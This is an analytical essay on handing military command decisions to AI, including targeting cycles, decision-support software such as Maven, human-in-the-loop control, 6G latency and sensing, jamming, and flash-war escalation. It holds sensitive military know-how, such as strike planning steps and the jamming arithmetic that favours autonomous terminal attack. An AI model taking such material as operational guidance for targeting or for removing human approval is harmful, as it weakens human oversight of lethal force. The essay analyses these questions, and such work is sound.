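# Delegating military decisions to AI in 6G-enabled warfare: the case for and against enhancing or replacing human command

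## Which military decisions can be handed to AI

Command is the legal authority and the practical task of deciding what a military force will do, and of answering for the result. Commanders share the work with staff officers, who gather and interpret information, draft plans and turn the chosen plan into orders. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that software has helped with this work since the 1970s, at first by following decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Such programs are usually called decision support systems, which a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions.

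Artificial intelligence has expanded what military software can do, from spotting a truck in a video to drafting a plan of attack. Armed forces now use it in war, and faster networks, including the planned sixth generation of mobile technology (6G), would give it more data. How much it should decide is disputed. Delegation means letting a system make a decision that a person would otherwise make. It can happen formally, under a rule that permits it, or without anyone having chosen it, when people routinely approve whatever the software proposes.

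### A strike on a bridge

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the example of an army commander who wants to trap enemy troops by having aircraft destroy a bridge at a set hour. It calls targeting a command function and divides the targeting cycle into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons and forces, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment.

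Someone first has to decide what the campaign is for and why this river matters to it. Specialists then make the case for attacking the bridge, setting out what crosses it, what the enemy would lose without it, and what harm an attack might do nearby. Intelligence agencies check the evidence, and the staff check that an attack would comply with the law of war. The bridge may end up on the no-strike list. Otherwise it goes on a ranked list that needs approval from the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services in the operation.

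Then planners choose a weapon. Destroying a bridge takes a different bomb from closing it for a day. The planners match the bomb to an aircraft and crew, and add escorts, jamming aircraft and tankers. The resulting air tasking order lists every mission for a 24-hour period, down to callsigns and radio frequencies. After the missions, analysts report the damage, which shapes the next list.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) put the preparation at 72 hours in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and it means that three or four days pass between the guidance and the strike even when everything works. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two researchers saw this delay frustrate General Tommy Franks, who wanted about two dozen known targets hit sooner than the cycle allowed.

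All of that is deliberate targeting. If the enemy column reaches the bridge a day early, the staff switch to dynamic targeting. Its steps in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Only a few aircraft stand by for this, so the staff cannot handle dozens of changes at once this way.

Officers often summarise the whole process as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), recounts that John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised it as a mental model for fighter pilots. In the bridge example, observing means collecting drone footage of a column. Orienting means concluding that the column is armour, that it will cross on Thursday, and that trapping it would matter.

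Boyd's later lectures put more weight on orientation than on the popular lesson drawn from his work, which is to go round the loop faster than the opponent. According to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025), he held that the real advantage came from disrupting how an adversary understands the situation, and that speed alone would not provide it. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) applies this to automation, arguing that sensors widen observation, algorithms speed up decisions and machines multiply action, while orientation still depends on whether the underlying picture is right. If a line of buses has been mistaken for a military column, a faster loop only means that the buses are bombed sooner.

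### Four kinds of software

Wood and colleagues want to avoid the word "AI" in these debates where possible, because a valid criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. Four kinds of software matter for the bridge. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and US forces use to combine intelligence and plan strikes, includes functions from all four.

Image recognition models find objects. Maven, for example, puts a yellow box around possible targets on live drone or satellite video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. These models perform badly on scenes unlike those they were trained on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a tank detector trained on winter or European pictures and then used in a desert. The confidence score beside the label is of limited help because the models can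 be wrong with high confidence.

Data fusion puts video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024. Planners have kept target lists in separate Excel files and PowerPoint slides, so anyone working from an old copy may order a strike on something a colleague has already moved to the no-strike list. Fusion fixes this by showing everyone the same entry, but it does not correct an entry that is out of date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may stop double-checking because they assume the system has done it for them.

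Optimisation software looks for the best use of limited resources. Getting bombs from bases to targets resembles the parcel delivery problem that FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve every day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a draft schedule for a day's missions in minutes and a reviewed one in perhaps a few hours, compared with 12 to 18 hours now. If a strike on a bridge moved up by a day, planners would no longer have to work out every resulting swap of aircraft and tankers by hand. But the software cannot tell whether its instructions are wrong, so if it were given the wrong bridge as a target, it would still plan an efficient strike on it.

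Large language models can summarise reports, answer questions and draft orders. Their best-known failure is inventing plausible falsehoods. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco therefore limit them to narrow jobs, such as sanitising documents for partner nations. Others would give them a wider role. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, which are plans for which forces do what, where and when. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a staff to compare.

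Some of these failures are easier to catch than others. A pilot notices when the schedule sends her to a tanker that is not there, but nothing similar reveals a misread intention, because every later step can still go perfectly. Language models are moving into orientation, the part of the loop where mistakes are hardest to see.

The table follows the bridge through the air tasking cycle, with Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's timings and their judgement of what AI could do. The system they describe does not yet exist. They expect data to be the main obstacle, because much of what the system would need is in the slides and spreadsheets of individual units.

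| Step | Hours before the day's flying | What people do | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Turn the campaign's aims into direction for air forces | Outside the study, as strategic planning |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Propose, check and rank targets | Keep one current list for every headquarters |
| Weaponeering | 48 to 18 | Match weapons to targets and desired damage | Assemble the facts; experienced planners still choose |
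| Allocation | 48 to 18 | Share out aircraft, crews and tankers | Produce most of the schedule |
| Orders | 18 to 12 | Write the detailed instructions | Write nearly all of them, for people to review |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | Fly, watch and adapt | Correlate incoming information, as existing tools already do |
| Assessment | During and after | Estimate the damage | Speed up the reading of mission reports |

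### In, on and out of the loop

Arguments about control are usually about how much of a role a person has in the system's actions. A human is in the loop if they must approve each action, as when an officer must approve an attack on a bridge. They are on the loop if they can only supervise the system and stop it, and out of the loop if nobody has a part in what the system does once it has started.

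Weapons that operate without a human in the loop have existed for decades. Wood and colleagues define autonomous weapons as systems that can select and engage targets without human input at the time, and their examples include Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars. A weapon can also start an attack with a human in the loop and finish it without one. A Ukrainian manufacturer sells a module that lets a drone complete its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator.

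"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that this final decision comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Their earlier essay, *Losing the Loop* (2026), sorts autonomy into five levels, with human judgement starting to narrow at level two, where the software only ranks options and a person still holds the authority. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also disputes the idea that advice leaves human judgement intact.

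The software might offer the officer three ways to bomb the bridge but no way to block the road beyond it. Whichever option she picks, she decides only the method of attack, because the software has already selected the target.

Human staffs also narrow the options, but a commander who picks among three staff plans is still in command because she can ask for a fourth or ask why an option was dropped. To have the same control when software narrows the options, she needs a system that can show what it left out and why, and enough time to look.

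People may have too little time to judge each decision themselves. CSET's 2024 study of Maven described the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, as reported in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. One person handling them all would have 3.6 seconds for each, and twenty people sharing them evenly would have 72 seconds. That could be enough to confirm a tank that a drone has followed all morning, but it is not enough to find out who lives in a house. People short of time may also develop automation bias, relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

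The difference between enhancing command and replacing it is a matter of degree. Johnson calls this a "blurred human-machine decision-making continuum" in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI*. A practical test is whether the person approving an action has the time, information and authority to refuse it, and whether people in that post ever do. If not, the organisation has delegated the decision, even if its rules say that the person decides.

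### Tactical, operational and strategic decisions

Armed forces sort decisions into three levels. Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, for example which aircraft should attack a bridge, with what weapon, and whether to abort if a bus appears. Operational decisions concern how engagements fit together in a campaign, for example whether to cut the river crossings this week or attack air defences instead. Strategic decisions concern whether to fight the war, for what aims and within what limits.

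An argument that holds at one level of command can fail at another, partly because the software has to predict different things. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about how people will interact, for which both accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Physical laws can be used to predict a bomb's fall or a tanker's fuel use, but not whether losing a bridge will make an enemy general retreat or his government widen the war. Predictions about people make up a larger share at higher levels of command.

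Goals also get harder to write down. Gallitelli, an Italian army major, recalls how the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the count to please their superiors, and even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of the Viet Cong's determination. Only 2 per cent of the American commanders in Douglas Kinnard's later study thought the body count was an effective measure of progress. An optimiser set to maximise it would have pursued the wrong goal more efficiently.

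Whether a decision is tactical, operational or strategic is only a rough guide to whether AI can make it, though. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* offers a better guide. It suggests that machines may be able to replace people where the problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful, a combination it considers rare in war. Allocating a day's aircraft is an operational task that comes close to meeting both conditions, while telling a fighter from a farmer is a tactical one that often meets neither.

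### Three positions

The most cautious position is that AI should only advise. Software finds, sorts, predicts and drafts, and people make every choice that commits force. Gallitelli defends a version of this position, arguing that war contains moral and human factors that no model captures. Limiting AI to advice keeps responsibility with people, where the law places it. The position is weak when people cannot judge the advice they get, as with the officer who has 3.6 seconds, because they are then in effect delegating the decision to the AI.

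A middle position is to let AI decide within limits that people set beforehand, such as a class of target, an area, a period and a ceiling on expected civilian harm. Annett and Giordano propose something close to this: building the commander's intent into the software as constraints and priorities, so that human choices limit the automated ones from the start. They point out that requiring approval for every intermediate step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. This approach depends on whether people can write limits that still make sense when the enemy does something unexpected, and whether the system stays within them.

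The most far-reaching position is that AI should replace most command functions. Software would interpret the situation, choose the plan and direct its execution, while people would set the aims of the war and perhaps keep the power to halt it. To justify this, its defenders would have to show that machines interpret situations better than experienced staffs, that they remain reliable in a crisis when an adversary is trying to deceive them, and that someone could still fairly be held responsible for what they did. Evidence of faster scheduling or better image recognition would not be enough.

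## What 6G would change about the speed of military decisions

Supporters of delegation predict that 6G will bring in more data and more targets than people can handle, so machines will have to decide, while opponents predict that better links will keep people in control because a commander far from the fighting will see the sensor data. Both predictions depend on what 6G will do, and engineers are planning a less dramatic network than much of the writing about it describes.

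### What engineers plan to build

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, sets the overall aims for 6G. ITU (2023) lists six usage scenarios. Three extend the aims of 5G: immersive communication such as holographic calls, very reliable, low-delay links for jobs like controlling factory machines, and connections for huge numbers of sensors. The other three are coverage in remote places, networks that run AI as well as carry data, and integrated sensing and communication, in which the network's radio signals also detect and locate objects.

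The ITU suggested 0.1 to 1 millisecond as a research target for latency, which here means the delay added by the radio link. Some academic papers present the lower figure as settled. For example, *Where 6G Stands Today* (Tika, Haqiq and colleagues, 2025) gives 6G's latency as 0.1 milliseconds and its peak speed as one terabit per second.

Companies write the 6G specifications through 3GPP, the industry body behind every mobile standard since 3G. According to *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (Shafi, Larsson and colleagues, 2026), 3GPP's 6G targets call for more capacity than its 5G targets but allow the same delay or more.

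| 3GPP target | 5G | 6G |
|---|---|---|
| Peak download speed | 20 Gbit/s | 36 Gbit/s |
| Average download capacity in a dense city, per unit of spectrum | 7.8 bit/s/Hz | 23.4 bit/s/Hz |
| Radio delay, ordinary broadband | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| Radio delay, most urgent traffic | 0.5 ms | 1 ms |
| Control-signalling delay | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| Connected devices per square kilometre | 1 million | 1 million |

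Shafi and colleagues point out that the "1 ms" of 5G was a one-way target for the radio network under test conditions, not for the whole journey. A message also has to cross cables and computers and wait behind other traffic. Distance adds a delay that no radio can remove. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so an order sent 10,000 kilometres by fibre takes at least 50 milliseconds. A message relayed by a geostationary satellite, 36,000 kilometres up, takes about 240 milliseconds.

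Engineers can shorten the distance data travels by putting computers near the people and sensors that use them, an approach called edge computing. A server in a vehicle beside the river could analyse drone footage of a bridge without sending it to another continent. Low-orbit satellites also help reduce delay, since a signal can travel up to a satellite at 600 kilometres and back down in as little as 4 milliseconds. 6G is meant to include satellites from the start, whereas 5G added them in a later release.

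Sensing is the bigger novelty. A mast sends out a signal, and the same mast or another one picks up the echo. The delay gives the distance to an object, and the shift in frequency gives its speed. Varshney (2026), in *ISAC in 3GPP*, gives the finest separation in range at which the network can tell two objects apart as roughly

Δr = c / 2B

where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth of the signal. A bandwidth of 100 megahertz separates objects 1.5 metres apart, and 400 megahertz separates objects about 40 centimetres apart.

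A system that locates an object accurately may still be unable to tell two objects apart. For drones, the 3GPP study that Varshney describes uses baseline accuracy targets of 10 metres horizontally and vertically and 5 metres per second in speed, at 90 per cent confidence. That would be enough to warn a base and point a camera at the drone, but not to determine who was flying it or whether it carried a bomb.

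### The timetable and the armed forces

Nobody can buy a 6G network yet. Lipford (2026), in *June 3GPP meetings mark beginning of 6G era for public safety*, reports that 3GPP plans to freeze the protocols in December 2028 and the last technical definitions in March 2029. 3GPP's study of the 6G radio was about 39 per cent complete in June 2026.

In a parallel process, ITU experts agreed on 20 performance requirements in February 2026 and sent them for approval at a meeting due on 1 December. ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026) notes that these requirements do not guarantee performance in real deployments. In *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization*, Lee expects ITU to accept candidate technologies from February 2027 and approve the final standard by June 2030. Commercial networks should appear around then, and military versions could take longer.

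The change may also be gradual. According to Montojo's *Building the 6G standard* (2026), 3GPP has made 5G technologies the foundation of the 6G radio. Some 6G features are already appearing on 5G equipment. AT&T and Ericsson have demonstrated drone detection using existing base-station hardware, according to Fierce Network's *ISAC POC targets public safety use cases with drone defense*. Lockheed Martin's *Startup Speed, Mission Focus* (2026) describes a prototype that does the same with a commercial 5G network.

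American military interest centres on this kind of sensing. The Pentagon's FutureG Office researches future wireless technology and promotes the military use of commercial standards. Smith's *National Spectrum Consortium Opens ISAC Prototype Competition for FutureG Program* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the office asked companies for sensing prototypes, allowing up to 24 months to build some of them. The office has also funded a $28 million contract with Cohere Technologies. ComSoc Techblog's *Cohere’s $28M U.S. DoD FutureG ISAC contract* says the aim is constant surveillance of air and ground through commercial networks, using signals that look like ordinary phone traffic.

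Albon (2024), in *Pentagon readies for 6G, the next of wave of wireless network tech*, described the United States as racing China to shape 6G. A Chinese defence newspaper had published an article about 6G in battle as early as 2020, but this was three years before the ITU published its framework, so its account of what the network would do could only be speculative.

Current equipment is more modest. In October 2020 the Pentagon announced $600 million for 5G experiments at five bases, including some on warehouses and dispersed command posts. The US Army's current project is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a new network and software for its headquarters. Lawrence (2026) reports in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps was the first unit to replace an older network with the prototype under the army's new fielding process. Two divisions had already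 experimented with it for more than a year. Any effect networks have on command before 2030 will come from systems like this one.

### A time budget

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a headquarters takes 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, to decide on a strike. The staff spend 1,138 seconds planning, the commander spends 60 seconds approving, and messages take 2 seconds to cross the network. A network with no delay would save less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

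Now suppose AI drafts the plan in 10 seconds. The total falls to 72 seconds, and approval takes 83 per cent of it. A perfect network would still save only 2 seconds, while dropping the approval would save 60.

| Illustrative budget, in seconds | Staff plan, person approves | AI plans, person approves | AI plans, nobody approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 1,138 | 10 | 10 |
| Approval | 60 | 60 | 0 |
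| Network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1,200 | 72 | 12 |
| Time a perfect network would save | 0.17% | 2.8% | 17% |

Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If one part of a process takes up a fraction p of the total time, and that part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Planning takes up 94.8% of the original 1,200 seconds. AI makes planning about 114 times faster, which makes the whole decision 16.7 times faster. Even with instant planning, the decision could be at most 1/(1 − 0.948), or about 19, times faster, because the approval and the network would still take 62 seconds.

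The table's last column matters most for delegation because it shows that network delay becomes a large share of the total only once human approval is removed. A faster network therefore helps most when a force has already stopped requiring that approval, and it gives other forces little reason to stop. The temptation to remove approval comes from fast planning software, if it proves as fast in practice as in this example.

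The 2 seconds could be far too low for a unit that has to move large files. Ten gigabytes of drone video take 800 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second, the rate the ITU set for 5G users across a coverage area, and 160 seconds at 500 megabits per second, one of the rates it suggests for 6G. The faster network would save more than ten minutes. But software on the drone might save as much time on the old network by picking out the one minute of video that matters and sending only that.

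Broken links also delay decisions more than slow ones do. A unit that waits ten minutes for a signal loses 300 times the 2 seconds shown in the table. Most commanders would gain more from a network that reliably reaches them than from one that is a few milliseconds faster.

### Where milliseconds matter

Some military tasks depend on timing measured in milliseconds. Two drones in a swarm that fly towards each other at 30 metres per second each close 6 metres in a tenth of a second, so late position reports could make them collide. An interceptor and a missile that approach each other at a combined 3,000 metres per second close 30 metres in 10 milliseconds, which is enough to turn a hit into a miss. People need about a fifth of a second to react to even a simple signal, so machines have to do the steering, with or without 6G.

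Khurshid, Javaid and Saeed (2026), in *A Communication-Centric 6G–LLM Architecture for Scalable Tactical Autonomous Defense Vehicle Networks*, simulated teams of 5 to 30 military vehicles. With 30 vehicles, a design that combined 6G with a language model had a delay of 29 milliseconds, compared with 118 for 5G with conventional AI. Its missions succeeded 83 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent. The simulation used 6G's target figures rather than real equipment, and the two designs differed in software as well as network. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 1.3 metres in the time saved. That might prevent a crash in a convoy but would make no noticeable difference to an officer deciding where the convoy should go.

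If radar detects an incoming missile 100 kilometres away, travelling at 2,000 metres per second, the defenders have 50 seconds before it arrives. A person may have time to decide whether to launch an interceptor, but the interceptor's guidance needs corrections within milliseconds. A commander could therefore automate the guidance and still make the launch decision.

### More targets than people can check

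The prediction that 6G will force armies to delegate decisions to AI reasonably assumes that they would see many more possible targets. If phone masts can detect drones and vehicles, any town with good coverage could become a sensor network. An army would also get more false alarms. The study that Varshney describes uses 5 per cent as a reference rate for false alarms. At that rate, 10,000 checks of empty sky would produce 500 false alarms before further filtering.

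Suppose 20 officers can each check one possible target a minute, or 1,200 an hour between them. If new sensors raise the number of possible targets from 1,000 to 5,000 an hour, the officers fall behind by 3,800 every hour. It seems to follow that machines must take over the checking.

But the army can't strike 5,000 targets in an hour. If it has the aircraft and shells for only 300, the officers need to approve only 300, so they have four minutes to judge each one.

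A person or software still has to pick the 300. If software picks them by ranking the candidates, it narrows the officers' options before they see them, as in the bridge example. People can keep some control over the ranking by setting its criteria and checking a random sample of what it rejects. They can also use the extra data to examine fewer targets more closely, since a second view of a column might show that it consists of buses.

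6G would create strong pressure to delegate the sorting, but much less to delegate the approval. The pressure to delegate approval would grow if an army had enough cheap drones to attack everything it finds, because weapons would no longer be scarce. Striking more targets sooner might not help to win the war.

### Jamming and control from a distance

Better links would help people supervise from a distance. A satellite could carry video from a valley with no phone mast to a headquarters where a lawyer and an analyst who knows the district could review it. Someone could then call off an attack that otherwise could not be stopped. Even with better links, supervisors would still need time to review the video and the authority to refuse an attack.

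They would also need the link to survive, and the enemy has every reason to attack it. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a receiver is listening to. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so for simple antennas the noise exceeds the signal by a factor of

(P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the powers of the jammer and the friendly transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the receiver. If the two transmit with equal power, a drone 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from a jammer receives noise 100 times stronger than its orders. An attacking drone usually flies away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers. Its link is therefore likely to be weakest just before the strike, when a person would most want to intervene.

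Engineers have some ways to keep links working despite interference. Antennas can concentrate a signal in one direction and reject noise from another. Devices can relay messages to one another, and Lipford reports that 3GPP has extended this to allow up to two more relays. 3GPP has also approved work on satellite links that keep running when satellite navigation fails. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, though the cable limits their range.

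Still, the designers of 6G have mostly planned for peaceful settings. The seven environments that Lee lists for the ITU's evaluation of 6G are indoor, urban and rural settings, such as shopping malls and factory halls, and none is a battlefield. Masts are also easy to find because they stay in one place and transmit, so an enemy can bomb the network as well as jam it.

Jamming favours on-board autonomy because a drone that can recognise its target does not need a link for the last kilometre. The Ukrainian module that finishes an attack after the link fails works this way. Designers have to choose in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact. If it turns back, jamming is enough to defeat the attack, but if it carries on, the enemy decides when human supervision ends.

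A compromise is to have a person approve a specific target while the link still works, and to let the weapon attack only that target. This works for a bridge, which will be in the same place two minutes later, but much less well for a road, where buses may have replaced the tanks by then. Better links are therefore least likely to preserve human control against an enemy with good jammers.

### What the network leaves out

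A working link may not carry everything a commander needs. Sensing and communication share radio equipment and spectrum, so the network has to divide its capacity between scanning the sky and sending data, and prioritize some data over others. Shafi and colleagues describe control loops in open 5G networks that run every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, far too fast for a person to approve each adjustment.

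6G would use more AI to run the network. Engineers are studying software that aims radio beams, predicts traffic, allocates capacity and switches off parts of the network to save energy. The ITU envisages networks that might, to some extent, organise and repair themselves without human intervention. The first versions will probably be much narrower. *Will there be a 7G?* (Aijaz, 2026) argues that near-term AI will perform specific functions that engineers can test, and that open-ended agents are poorly suited to real-time network control.

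Narrow software can still shape a decision about a strike. Suppose jamming cuts network capacity near the bridge. The software prioritises drone detection and short messages, and drops the video from a camera over the river. The officer sees a symbol for an armoured column, when the video would have shown her buses. She still has full authority to approve or refuse the strike, but she lacks the information that would have given her a reason to refuse.

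The design by Khurshid and colleagues would make such filtering routine. Software on each vehicle extracts objects and their positions from sensor data. A language model on a nearby server then turns them into a message of less than 512 bytes, with the object's type, a confidence score, its position, the context and a recommended action. In their example, the message reports a "hostile vehicle" with a confidence of 0.91 and recommends "intercept". The short messages helped cut communication traffic by 89 per cent in the simulation.

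That saving could let a team keep working over a poor link, but a person who receives only the message has nothing to check it against. As safeguards, the software compares each message with earlier observations, neighbouring vehicles look for contradictions, and doubtful cases can go to a person. If all the vehicles made the same mistake with high confidence, it could pass all these checks.

Armies that use commercial networks may not control the filtering. Varshney reports that 3GPP's sensing requirements include operator control and limits on who receives the results. A force that used a phone company's network abroad would depend on that company, and probably on its government, for some of its sensing data.

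Where an army controls the network, it can set priorities in advance, such as by reserving capacity for video of approved targets. The display can show how old each item is and which feeds the network has dropped. The system can also attach a picture to each message, so that an officer could check the label against it. On a healthy link this would add almost no network delay, since a still image of 50 kilobytes takes 4 milliseconds to send at 100 megabits per second.

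## The argument for delegation from speed and human limits

Engineers, officers and philosophers have each made part of the case for letting machines command. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. The side that decides faster gains the initiative.
2. People cannot absorb all the data a modern force collects, or answer a mass attack in time.
3. Fatigue, fear and anger lead people into errors and crimes that machines would avoid.
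4. A small headquarters with AI is harder to destroy than a large one without it.
5. If a rival delegates, everyone else has to follow.

Someone could accept most of these claims and still want a person to approve every strike. Much of the dispute is about how far each claim supports delegating decisions to AI, beyond giving commanders better software.

### Deciding faster than the enemy

If a force acts while its enemy is still deciding, the enemy ends up with a plan for a situation that no longer exists. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) makes a strong version of this argument, claiming that events on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace now interact too quickly for unaided people to follow, and that a side that acts coherently at computer speed can limit its opponent's choices in advance.

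The usual objection is that deciding quickly is not the same as judging well. Ramos (2026), who led a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes this objection in *We Shot the Wrong People*. Twenty hours into a firefight in 2009, his snipers reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. He authorised fire on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped, but he would not let it make the decision, because "AI computes; it does not judge." Judgement is needed, for example, when a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

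His story also counts against human judgement, which failed even though every source agreed. What matters is how often each kind of decision-maker is right and what a mistake costs. Suppose a force makes n decisions an hour, a fraction p of them are right, a right one gains G and a wrong one loses L. The net gain per hour is

n × [pG − (1 − p)L]

which is positive only if p is greater than L / (G + L). If a mistake costs three times what a success gains, that threshold is 75 per cent. A staff that makes 3 decisions an hour and gets 90 per cent right gains 1.8 units. A machine that makes 60 an hour gains 12 units if it is right 80 per cent of the time, but loses 12 if it is right 70 per cent of the time.

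Speed is therefore an advantage where machines are accurate enough for the stakes. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause errors. In a crowded street, where a mistake might do nine times as much harm as a success does good, the required accuracy rises to 90 per cent. The formula also treats each decision separately, but some of the worst risks arise when one decision provokes another.

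### Flash war

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down about 9 per cent and most of the way back up in roughly half an hour. In a "flash war", the military equivalent, automated forces would respond to one another until they were fighting a war that no leader chose.

Suppose two rivals each set their systems to answer a hostile move with one 1.2 times as strong. After 13 exchanges, the moves are more than ten times as strong as the first. If human staffs take an hour over each exchange, the two governments have 13 hours to talk. Machines that respond in ten seconds reach the same point in 130 seconds. If each response were only 0.8 times as strong as the last, the exchange would die out at any speed. The settings cause the escalation, and speed removes the time in which people could notice it and change them. Neither side can reliably test for the problem beforehand,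 because the outcome also depends on the other's secret software.

Writers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have raised the same worry. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, the Japanese colonel Takagi (2025) surveyed a year of articles in the PLA's newspaper and found warnings that operations could outpace political leaders and send a crisis out of control.

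One reply is that each state can limit what its machines do without a person, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Unlike an exchange, no authority can halt both sides of a war. But a state might let its machines shoot down incoming missiles and not attack the launchers, which gives the other side less to retaliate for. Annett proposes that people approve decisions that commit the state or risk escalation, and only supervise when speed matters more. That depends on somebody noticing, within those 130 seconds, that a routine exchange of fire now commits the state.

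### More data and more attackers than people can handle

In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) start from the finding that more information improves decisions only up to a point, after which it makes them worse. They want AI to condense unit reports into structured records, then pass each commander only the information they need. They report that Maven cut the time to turn satellite images into strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute.

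Matei and Reed open with a scene near Bakhmut in Ukraine. A captain gets one alert, about a suspected armoured column halted three kilometres away. Heat signatures come and go, and the software suggests an artillery staging point. He requests a strike without looking at the full video, and the ravine "flashes white". Matei and Reed present this as command working well, but the captain has seen nothing that could contradict the software. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese military writers call this danger an "information cocoon", in which people overlook sources and explanations that the system does not present.

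The captain could open the raw video when he had doubts, and he would probably have time to do so against a column that has stopped, but not against a mass attack. If 60 drones reach a base within two minutes and an officer needs ten seconds to judge each one, she can judge only 12 of them in that time.

A commander facing a mass drone attack can approve the defence against the whole raid, without judging each drone, and let machines aim and fire. The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system, a radar-guided gun in service since 2010, can engage targets unsupervised, but doctrine requires a person to authorise engagements to avoid hitting friendly forces. Mass attack is therefore a good reason to delegate individual shots, but a reason to delegate the decision to open fire only when the warning is too short for even one approval.

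### Mission command

Western armies try to practise mission command, in which a commander sets out what to achieve and leaves subordinates to decide how. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces it to 19th-century Prussia, where armies had become too fast and too spread out for one general to direct. AI and good networks could remove this reason for delegating, because a general who can see every platoon may start giving orders to platoons. The French Army has observed that centralising digital tools can discourage subordinates from using their initiative.

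The same tools can also help the platoon. Software running on its own vehicles could analyse data from its drones and suggest options without a link to headquarters, which would be especially useful when the enemy is jamming that link. Matei and Reed hope for this result, though they acknowledge the temptation to micromanage. Much depends on which level of command gets the software, and on whether generals refrain from using what they can see to direct the platoon themselves.

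Replacing commanders with AI fits less well with mission command than using AI to inform them. Subordinates can improvise only if they understand what their commander wants and why. A lieutenant who knows that destroying a bridge is meant to trap an enemy column can block the road instead if the bridge is full of refugees. If the software gives her only a target and a time, she has no basis for choosing an alternative.

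### Fear, anger and fatigue

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has made the best-known moral argument for autonomy. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It can be designed without fear, anger, or the human tendency to distort new information to fit existing expectations. It could also report crimes that a soldier's comrades would cover up.

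His main evidence is a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. The rate was nearly twice as high among soldiers with high levels of anger. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

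These are real failings, but Arkin compares them with robots that did not exist. He acknowledges "daunting problems", including how to put the law of war into a form a machine can reason with and how to tell fighters from civilians better than people can. A weapon can also keep its operator safe without being autonomous. Someone flying a drone from Nevada has no need to shoot first. Arkin answers that distance causes its own "numbed killing", and a remote pilot can still be angry or exhausted.

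A harder objection is that some leaders want crimes committed. Arkin lists genocide, revenge and strategic usefulness among the reasons civilians die in war. He calls such thinking alien to AI, but the people who give AI its orders can think this way. Some soldiers refuse criminal orders, while an obedient machine would carry them out. Arkin would build legal limits into the machine, but a government willing to order a massacre could have them removed.

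In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow traces two rounds of the debate between Arkin and his critics. He concludes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but still strong enough to support a ban.

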